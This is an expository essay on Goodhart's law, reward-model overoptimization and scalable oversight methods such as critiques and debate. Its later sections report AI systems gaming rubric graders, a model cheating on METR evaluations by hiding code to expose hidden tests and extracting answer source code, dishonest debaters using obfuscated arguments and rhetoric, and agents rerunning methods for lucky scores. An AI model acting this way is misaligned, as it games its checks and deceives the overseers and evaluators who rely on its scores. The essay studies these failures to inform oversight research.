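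Realists have replied in several ways. David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection for survival would have pushed people's values roughly towards the truth without anybody having to perceive it. But his argument starts from a value judgment, which Street would say is itself a product of selection. Derek Parfit argued that natural selection gave people a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that they have since used it to find truths that did not help their ancestors survive, as they have in mathematics. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs and seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, whereas moral philosophers who have read the same arguments have disagreed for centuries.

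Ashby's design needs a channel, G, that signals whether the condition is met. Checkmate on the board does this for the chess machine, and the count of collapses does it for the nurse. Even if moral realism is true, the only signals people have about moral truth are their own considered judgments and the arguments they find convincing, which Rawls's method also uses. A realist and an anti-realist who want to revise their values will therefore do much the same things. If two careful people settle on different final criteria, the realist will add that at least one of them must be wrong, but has no further signal to show which.

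## The view that strong selection spoils an imperfect criterion

Ashby's machine needs a test it can apply, whether or not anybody has settled which final criterion is right. The test is usually a proxy, a measurable criterion used in place of what people want. A hospital manager who wants patients to recover might choose among treatments by counting how many patients go home within a week. Among the few treatments doctors already use, the count is a fair guide, because patients who go home early are mostly well. But if she searches thousands of possible treatment policies for the highest count, she will probably find one that sends everybody home on the sixth day, including those who are still ill.

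This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law concerns cases where stricter selection favours the options where the proxy is wrong. This is worse than a test that ignores a difference between two passing options, because such a test leaves their relative chances as the generator set them.

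### Best of *n*

Engineers often improve a language model's answers by best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* answers to a question, a second program scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This is Ashby's amplifier with the model as the generator and the scoring program as the criterion. However, Ashby's machine stops at the first option that passes, while best-of-*n* always tries all *n*.

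The usual measure of how hard such a system selects is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each answer's probability, averaged over the answers the system gives. For a pass-or-fail test it agrees with Ashby's count, so a test that passes one option in a thousand provides about 10 bits of selection. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

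For best of *n*, let *v* be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. Before selection, every *v* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of *n* answers falls below *v* only if all *n* do, which has probability *v*ⁿ, so selection makes an answer at *v* exactly *nv*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is therefore

∫₀¹ *nv*ⁿ⁻¹ ln(*nv*ⁿ⁻¹) d*v* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats

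For *n* = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits. It is less than 10 bits because the best of a thousand draws does not always come from the top thousandth of all possible answers. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula gives an upper limit for a model with a limited number of possible answers. If a model gives four equally likely answers, even a million samples can select no more than 2 bits.

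Suppose now that each answer's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. On average, half of that score is error, so the winner's true value averages only 2.3.

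| Answers tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this case more selection always helps. The harm is only that anyone who believes the scores will expect twice as much as she gets. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. When value and error both average zero, the expected true value is

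score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a score of about 10 and is worth about 1.

### Errors with heavy tails

The gain can vanish altogether if extreme errors, though rare, are much commoner than a bell curve allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for a machine that accepts a random option scoring at least *t*, which is the kind of test Ashby's machine uses. Their theorem has three conditions:

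- The true value *V* and the error *X* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is "subexponential". As *x* grows, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than *x* approaches twice the chance that a single error does, so a very large total nearly always comes from one extreme error.
- *V* has a sufficiently lighter tail than *X*. For some *p* > 1, the ratio *t*ᵖ × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) falls to zero as *t* grows.

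Under these conditions, the average true value of the accepted options, E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*], approaches E[*V*] as *t* grows. In the limit, the machine does no better than choosing at random from everything the generator proposes.

In this example, an option passes if its value plus its error is at least 10. If both are standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, so options that pass tend to be good. If value is still normal but the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1, one option in a thousand has an error above 10, while fewer than one in three million has a value above 5. Nearly all the options that pass then do so because of their error, and their values are ordinary. The table compares these errors with normal ones at the same pass rate.

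| Pass mark with heavy-tailed errors | Share that pass | Average true value | With normal errors, same share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 90 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 | 3.5 |

Mild selection works equally well with either kind of error, so a designer who tried only the lowest mark could not detect the difference.

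Kwa and colleagues also proved that the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the pass mark rises, provided that the error's tail shrinks so fast that P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero, and that *V* is independent of the error and has no upper limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the value is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the value lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every value, but only mediocre options can score above their true value. At a high pass mark these options far outnumber the excellent ones, so the average true value does not grow without limit.

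To find out which case applies in practice, they sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests and were ambiguous in one. A direct search for texts with extreme scores found no very high ones. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. They also thought the errors of real reward models were probably not independent of the true value.

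### Criteria that omit something

A proxy can fail without any random error if it covers only part of what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses some of them. The proxy increases with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the machine makes the proxy as high as possible.

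One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. People care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because the other two are hard to measure. The starting amounts below are invented.

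| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine does good at first, because revenue and quality were scarce, but then reverses those gains by taking resources from the attributes the proxy omits.

The loss in this example is modest because the machine gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. The theorem covers worlds where cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. In such worlds, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a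 loss. The first condition is plausible where people care less and less about each extra unit of something. The second is less general, since many things people value can't become indefinitely bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that three changes to the model help:

- The machine keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was. A gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, but the machine has to recognise a large and unknown set of attributes to leave alone.
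- People replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine may waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. If it is efficient, people can choose the attributes where a little more resource would add most value, and the true value will rise as long as the machine moves slowly enough between replacements.
- People do both, each time naming only the attributes where extra resources matter most and least, while the machine holds the rest constant. With well-behaved preferences and constraints, this converges to the best possible state.

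In the recommendation example, extra resources at first add the most value in revenue and quality, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. When all four amounts reach 5, extra resources add the same value in every attribute, and people should stop the machine. To recognize that point, they have to know how much they care about diversity and well-being, although they couldn't write either into the proxy.

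The proxy's error doesn't have to be large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching a final goal and then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If, say, the goal pays 1,000 and the agent then spends 10,000 steps earning nothing, it averages about 0.1 a step. A proxy that also pays 50 a step for standing at a useful stage on the way has only one number slightly wrong, but an agent that maximizes it will stand there forever and never reach the goal.

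### Measuring the spoilage

Gao and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model as a "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked them against the gold standard. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-*n* sampling it followed

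gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy. They had chosen this formula using samples up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it went on to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy was hardly better than chance.

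If the proxy had only normal, independent errors, the gold score would never have fallen. They favoured the explanation that strong selection produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the related argument that the proxy needs to be accurate among the best answers, rather than on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model.

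Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, they proved that

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the KL divergence in nats, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit holds because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the value of any others, so the machine can do no better than the best of those 2*M*. When *p* = 1, the limit is a gain of 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many human comparisons raise it by little more than a third.

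They tested the formula with a larger gold model, proxies of three sizes and best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly as √(ln *M*), which accounted for 95% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy the data were also consistent with growth as ln *M*, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted far worse. A model again stood in for people, so the result is about how well one model can learn another's preferences.

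### Models that game their graders

Many developers now train models with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to each question. A second model grades each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grading. With a weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the checkers' score levelled off. In the medical runs, the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected grew from 39% to 65%. The grader often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or inferred claims that the answers never made.

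With a strong grader, the rejected share in the medical runs stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. But a strong grader can't make up for a flawed rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete by the rubric's standard but less accurate, concise and relevant. The recommendation system that neglects diversity fails in much the same way.

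*MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same divergence with newer graders. Training reward rose as the scores from three stronger judges fell, partly because graders gave high marks for information that was missing from the answer. This divergence does not always occur. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), training with a rubric distilled from experts slightly improved answers according to two judges that never saw the rubric. On one judge's scale, for example, the score rose from 0.637 to 0.648.

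Models can also exploit flaws in the test itself, as AlphaEvolve did with its evaluators. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploit loopholes in tasks that involve tools, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning. This suggests that selecting harder on a score can teach a model to look for loopholes, although *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the comparison covers only one family of models and one set of tasks. A capable model need not exploit these particular loopholes, since both Claude models had a rate of 0%.

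### How powerful is GPT-5.6 Sol?

Evaluators also use a criterion when they measure a model's power, because they have to decide which attempts count as successes. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it was estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

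| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The top and bottom rows use the same attempts by the same model, but differ by a factor of at least 24. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

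Which row is right depends on what the number is for, so further testing alone could not settle it. An employer who wants working software should count the cheating as failure. Somebody worried about what the model could do to a poorly guarded computer system might count it as a sign of skill. Counting it as failure may also understate the model's honest ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

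### What people can do about it

The most direct reply is to select less. If the gold score follows the curve that Gao and colleagues found, it peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the designer should stop there. But the peak is hard to find without a gold standard. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to choose how hard to select at the moment of answering, and reports that it beats ordinary best-of-*n* sampling. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They compared how likely the model was to give certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the checkers' score peaked. The weak grader's own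 score gave no such signal, because it kept rising until the end or very near it.

Limiting the KL divergence offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, one option in a billion has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 1,500. A model that gives such an answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can get the same increase from errors above a million by giving such an answer once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents this, but a bound has a drawback. If the reward for a program that trades shares stops rising at some level of profit and stops falling at some level of loss, the program has no incentive to avoid larger losses, including ruin.

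Another reply is to use several criteria, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. If four graders each make independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average of their scores has a quarter of the error variance. The best of 1,000 answers is then worth 2.9 instead of 2.3, close to the 3.2 that a perfect criterion would give. But if half of each grader's error variance comes from a mistake they all share, four graders give only 2.5, and adding more can raise this to at most 2.6. Graders do seem to share mistakes. The weak grader that Mahmoud and colleagues studied failed about seven times as often as the strong one, but the different types of failure occurred in nearly the same proportions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a version of the idea that needs no additional graders, in which the model is trained on randomly chosen parts of a rubric.

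A machine can also allow for uncertainty about its aim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Peter Eckersley's argument that a machine's objective should always contain some uncertainty. One simple way to do this is to treat each score as evidence of value and discount it by its likely error. Suppose one answer scores 6 with an error variance of 9, and another scores 3 with an error variance of 1. By Gao and colleagues' rule, the answers are worth 0.6 and 1.5, so the machine should choose the one with the lower score. A machine designed for errors that follow the heavy-tailed pattern above would value a score of 3 at about 1.2 and a score of 100 at about 0.04. This works only for errors that the designer has described, so it cannot correct for the omission of diversity if nobody has thought of it.

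The last reply is to update the criterion as failures appear, as the mathematicians did with AlphaEvolve's evaluators. Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth in reinforcement learning. If people train a fresh reward model at each of *k* equal stages, and some simplifying assumptions hold, the final gold score rises by

β*d* ln *k*

Ten stages therefore add 2.3β*d* and a hundred add 4.6β*d*, so each tenfold increase in the number of updates adds the same amount. The estimate also assumes that the people who supply the new labels can see what went wrong. Gao and colleagues noted that labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback seemed to grasp a ball but didn't. Labellers who can't tell the difference will pass the mistake on to every new version of the criterion.

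## Whether AI help improves an overseer's judgment

Labellers who misjudge whether a robot hand has grasped a ball may only need someone to point out the gap between its fingers and the ball. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed using other AI systems to point out such evidence. The overseer keeps her criterion, and the AI systems look for evidence relevant to it. Experiments suggest that this helps people answer questions with known answers, but the gains are modest and depend on how the help is arranged.

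### Amplification, critiques and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model on problems that no person can judge directly, by combining solutions to easier ones. They called it iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) sets out a simple version:

1. A person answers a question with access to a model. She can split the question into parts, give each part to a copy of the model, and combine the answers.
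2. Engineers train the model to imitate the answers that she gives with this help, a step known as distillation.
3. She uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the engineers train it again.

If an overseer splits each question into ten parts, and each copy of the model at first does as well on its part as she would in an hour, her first combined answer draws on ten hours of thought. A model that imitated her perfectly would then give each part the equivalent of ten hours of her thought, so her next answer would draw on 100 hours, and the one after that on 1,000. She supplies the criterion, her sense of how to divide a question and what counts as a good answer, and the models select the answers to the parts. Christiano and colleagues used no external reward function, so the scheme has no other standard for a good answer.

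Splitting a question into smaller ones accumulates errors as well as thought. If each question is split into ten, three rounds produce 1,000 small questions. If the model gets one in a thousand wrong, and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right about 37% of the time. Christiano and colleagues reported that the method learned complex behaviours efficiently, but they tested it on algorithmic tasks, where a computer can work out the right answer.

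An AI-written critique is a simpler kind of help. One model does a piece of work, another points out a flaw in it, and a person checks whether the flaw is real. If one line in a 10,000-line program is faulty, a critic that identifies it has selected one line out of 10,000, which is 13.3 bits of selection. The person supplies the standard for what counts as a fault and applies it to that one line.

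A critic's output is harder to use when it reports no fault. Suppose ten of 100 programs are faulty and the critic finds the fault in eight of them. The 92 programs with no confirmed fault still include two faulty ones, so the person has cut the rate of faults from 10% to about 2%. She can't tell from the critiques alone that two remain, and if the same training produced both the critic and the model that wrote the programs, both may miss the same faults.

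Debate lets an AI system reply to criticism of its answer. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. A reviewing model claims that a program fails because a library, a package of ready-made code, doesn't behave as the program's author assumed. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company has a different version installed. The judge can look up the installed version without reading the rest of the program. The debaters have selected the question that decides the dispute, and the judge supplies the test that answers it.

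### What perfect debaters could do

Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play on both sides, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For many of these problems, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the question's length.

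A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle the problems in a class called P. With one assistant, she can also settle problems where a "yes" comes with evidence she can check, a class called NP. For example, she couldn't factor a 600-digit number, but she could check an assistant's factors by multiplying them. If a second assistant can object, the first can reply, and the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, she can settle the problems in PSPACE.

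The board game Go shows why replies help so much. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within the next 200 moves. With 200 choices at each move, there are about 10⁴⁶⁰ possible continuations, too many for anyone to examine. In a debate, Alice claims that White can win and plays White, while Bob plays Black. If she is right, she has a winning answer to everything he tries; otherwise, he can beat her. If both play perfectly, this one game settles the question, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and count the final score.

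The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide this way, the number of queries the judge needs to make to the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making a question a thousand times longer therefore adds only a fixed number of queries.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which in Go could take longer than the age of the universe. It also assumes that the debate reaches a point the judge can decide, and that the judge decides it correctly. The rules of Go define winning before Alice and Bob begin. A debate about whether a benefit policy is fair reaches such a point only if the judge already has a definite standard for the small questions the debate reduces to.

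### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power can also lose when they are right. A dishonest debater can make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which breaks a false claim into parts so that one part must be false but nobody can tell which. In an example that Brown-Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work by Beth Barnes, Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows that she is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But no known method could find the factors in a reasonable time.

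Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to guess which claim is false. If one range in ten contains a factor at each stage, his chance of picking it five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. Once he picks a range without a factor, everything Alice says about it is true and she wins. A judge who trusted the quick test could settle this case by herself, so the example matters only as a model of arguments for which no such test exists. Such arguments have also arisen spontaneously in experiments.

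One remedy is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that people could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with limited computation. However, the author of a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works, and debate was attractive because it didn't require this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the short debate and changed the reward. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and breaks that part down in turn. At the last stage, a person judges a small claim. Alice's reward depends on how far Bob was wrong in the direction she named.

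With ten ranges, Bob can say that each of Alice's claims is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next stage, his estimate will be off by at most 0.01, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw she can't find herself.

Protection against a dishonest prover requires the estimator to have enough extra computing power. Ignoring constants, the extra power needed includes a factor of *q* × 2³ᑫ when Alice makes *q* subclaims at a time. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten, so debaters have to break questions into only a few parts at each stage.

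An honest prover wins under two further conditions. She must be able to answer every part herself, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies do, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

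The prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of times the argument is broken down. A proof of about a million steps, all of them essential, takes 20 halvings to reach a single step. Each halving has a ρ of 2, so the guarantee is 1/2²¹, or about one in two million, which a training process would have trouble distinguishing from zero. The method is conservative and rejects some correct but delicate arguments. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects with a new definition of stability.

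In both this work and the 2018 theorem, the person's verdicts on the smallest questions define what is correct. Perfect debaters would therefore help the overseer of the benefit agents apply her policy, but not correct its omissions.

### Judges, debaters and answer keys

Researchers usually test whether AI help improves judgment with questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model that knows more than they do and researchers score them against experts' answers. People using the model did better than both the model alone and people without it. In 2024 two groups, led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, found that debate between stronger models could make a weaker judge more accurate. But the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval could make its wrong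 answers more convincing without making it right more often.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how such results change as models improve. They used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. Some language models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and others judged the debates. More capable judges did better. More capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because the opponent arguing for the right answer was also more capable. Results were similar on two other collections of questions and mostly flat on a fourth.

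Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system had a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's. The estimate for debate was 51.7%, where a judge tossing a coin would get 50%. The estimates for three other games, including one where a model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it, were between 9.4% and 13.5%, and debate's was higher mainly because guessing succeeds more often in debate.

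The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so ten checks that each succeed 95% of the time would all succeed only 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues didn't observe such chains, and all of their judges were language models.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, and gave them factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In one arrangement, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the judge could question them. In the other, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

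Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The breakdown of the 448 consultancy sessions shows why a single adviser did not help.

| Judge's first answer | What the adviser argued for | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | A falsehood | 140 | 49.3% |
| Right | The truth | 135 | 89.6% |
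| Wrong | A falsehood | 90 | 18.9% |

The adviser persuaded 62 judges to abandon a wrong answer and 71 to abandon a correct one. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate, but debate's 4.7-point advantage over consultancy for these judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

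The judges' confidence improved less than their answers. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who said "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, so even after debate, people did only slightly better than that. AI judges given human-like personas were right more often than people, 78.5% of the time. Replacing human judges with AI might therefore raise accuracy on checkable claims, but it would no longer be helping a person judge.

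### When a debater uses rhetoric

Training a debater to win rewards it for whatever sways the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much this could matter, using detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by anchoring the judge on an early claim, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. They rewrote the truthful side as often as the false one, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right.

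Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought guilty, with a bonus for being right. The rhetoric moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching the rhetoric from one side to the other would therefore change a suspect's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually.

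The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Unscreened rhetoric would probably have had less effect on people. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways a judge, so the screened debates may better represent what an overseer would face.

Two findings suggest what might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side that had used such techniques chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. These are correlations, and more careful reading may explain both what people noticed and how they judged.

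Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, though. There were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order, so the two that opened with the truth may just have been easier.

Liu and colleagues had no group that worked without a debate, so their experiment doesn't show whether debate helps. Rahman and colleagues found that debate produced a gain of about seven points, while Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric produced a shift of about nine. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but an overseer can't assume that the gain from debate is much larger than the effect of manipulation.

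### Automated researchers

Amplification, critiques and debate all help a person reach a verdict. An overseer can also leave the verdicts to a test and ask AI systems to find something that passes, as Ashby's planners did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried out a study of this kind in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). For each of ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and revealing private information, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train the failure out of a small model.

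An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. The score was a geometric mean, so that an agent couldn't make up for a bad result on one benchmark with a good one on another. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents.

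For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods that the researchers chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method did better than these ideas on all seven failures they covered. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents' method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

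The comparison favours the agents in two ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, while the people offered about four ideas for each failure. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would beat the average by about 2.6 standard deviations and the best of four by about one. The secret benchmark supports the finding that the methods work, but it doesn't establish the exact size of the agents' lead.

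The agents did not do better when the researchers gave them a human idea to start from. People's important contribution was choosing a varied set of tests. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, and the varied set prevented this.

The tests also missed some damage to the model's general abilities. The rules disqualified any method that clearly caused such damage, but the samples were so small that a method could pass with a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points, which a user of the repaired model might well notice. Another Claude model looked for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of those cases, the agent had run the same method again in the hope of a lucky score.

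In an earlier study, from April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 5 choose the training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. In all these cases the agents greatly extended what people could do with a test, but the study did not examine whether anyone became better at judging models.

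### Which research can people check?

Benchmarks exist for only some of the questions that alignment researchers care about. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they only ask whether a measurement has improved. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the data, and experiments and mathematical proof have given them a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, people can do little except think about the arguments, and their record is much poorer.

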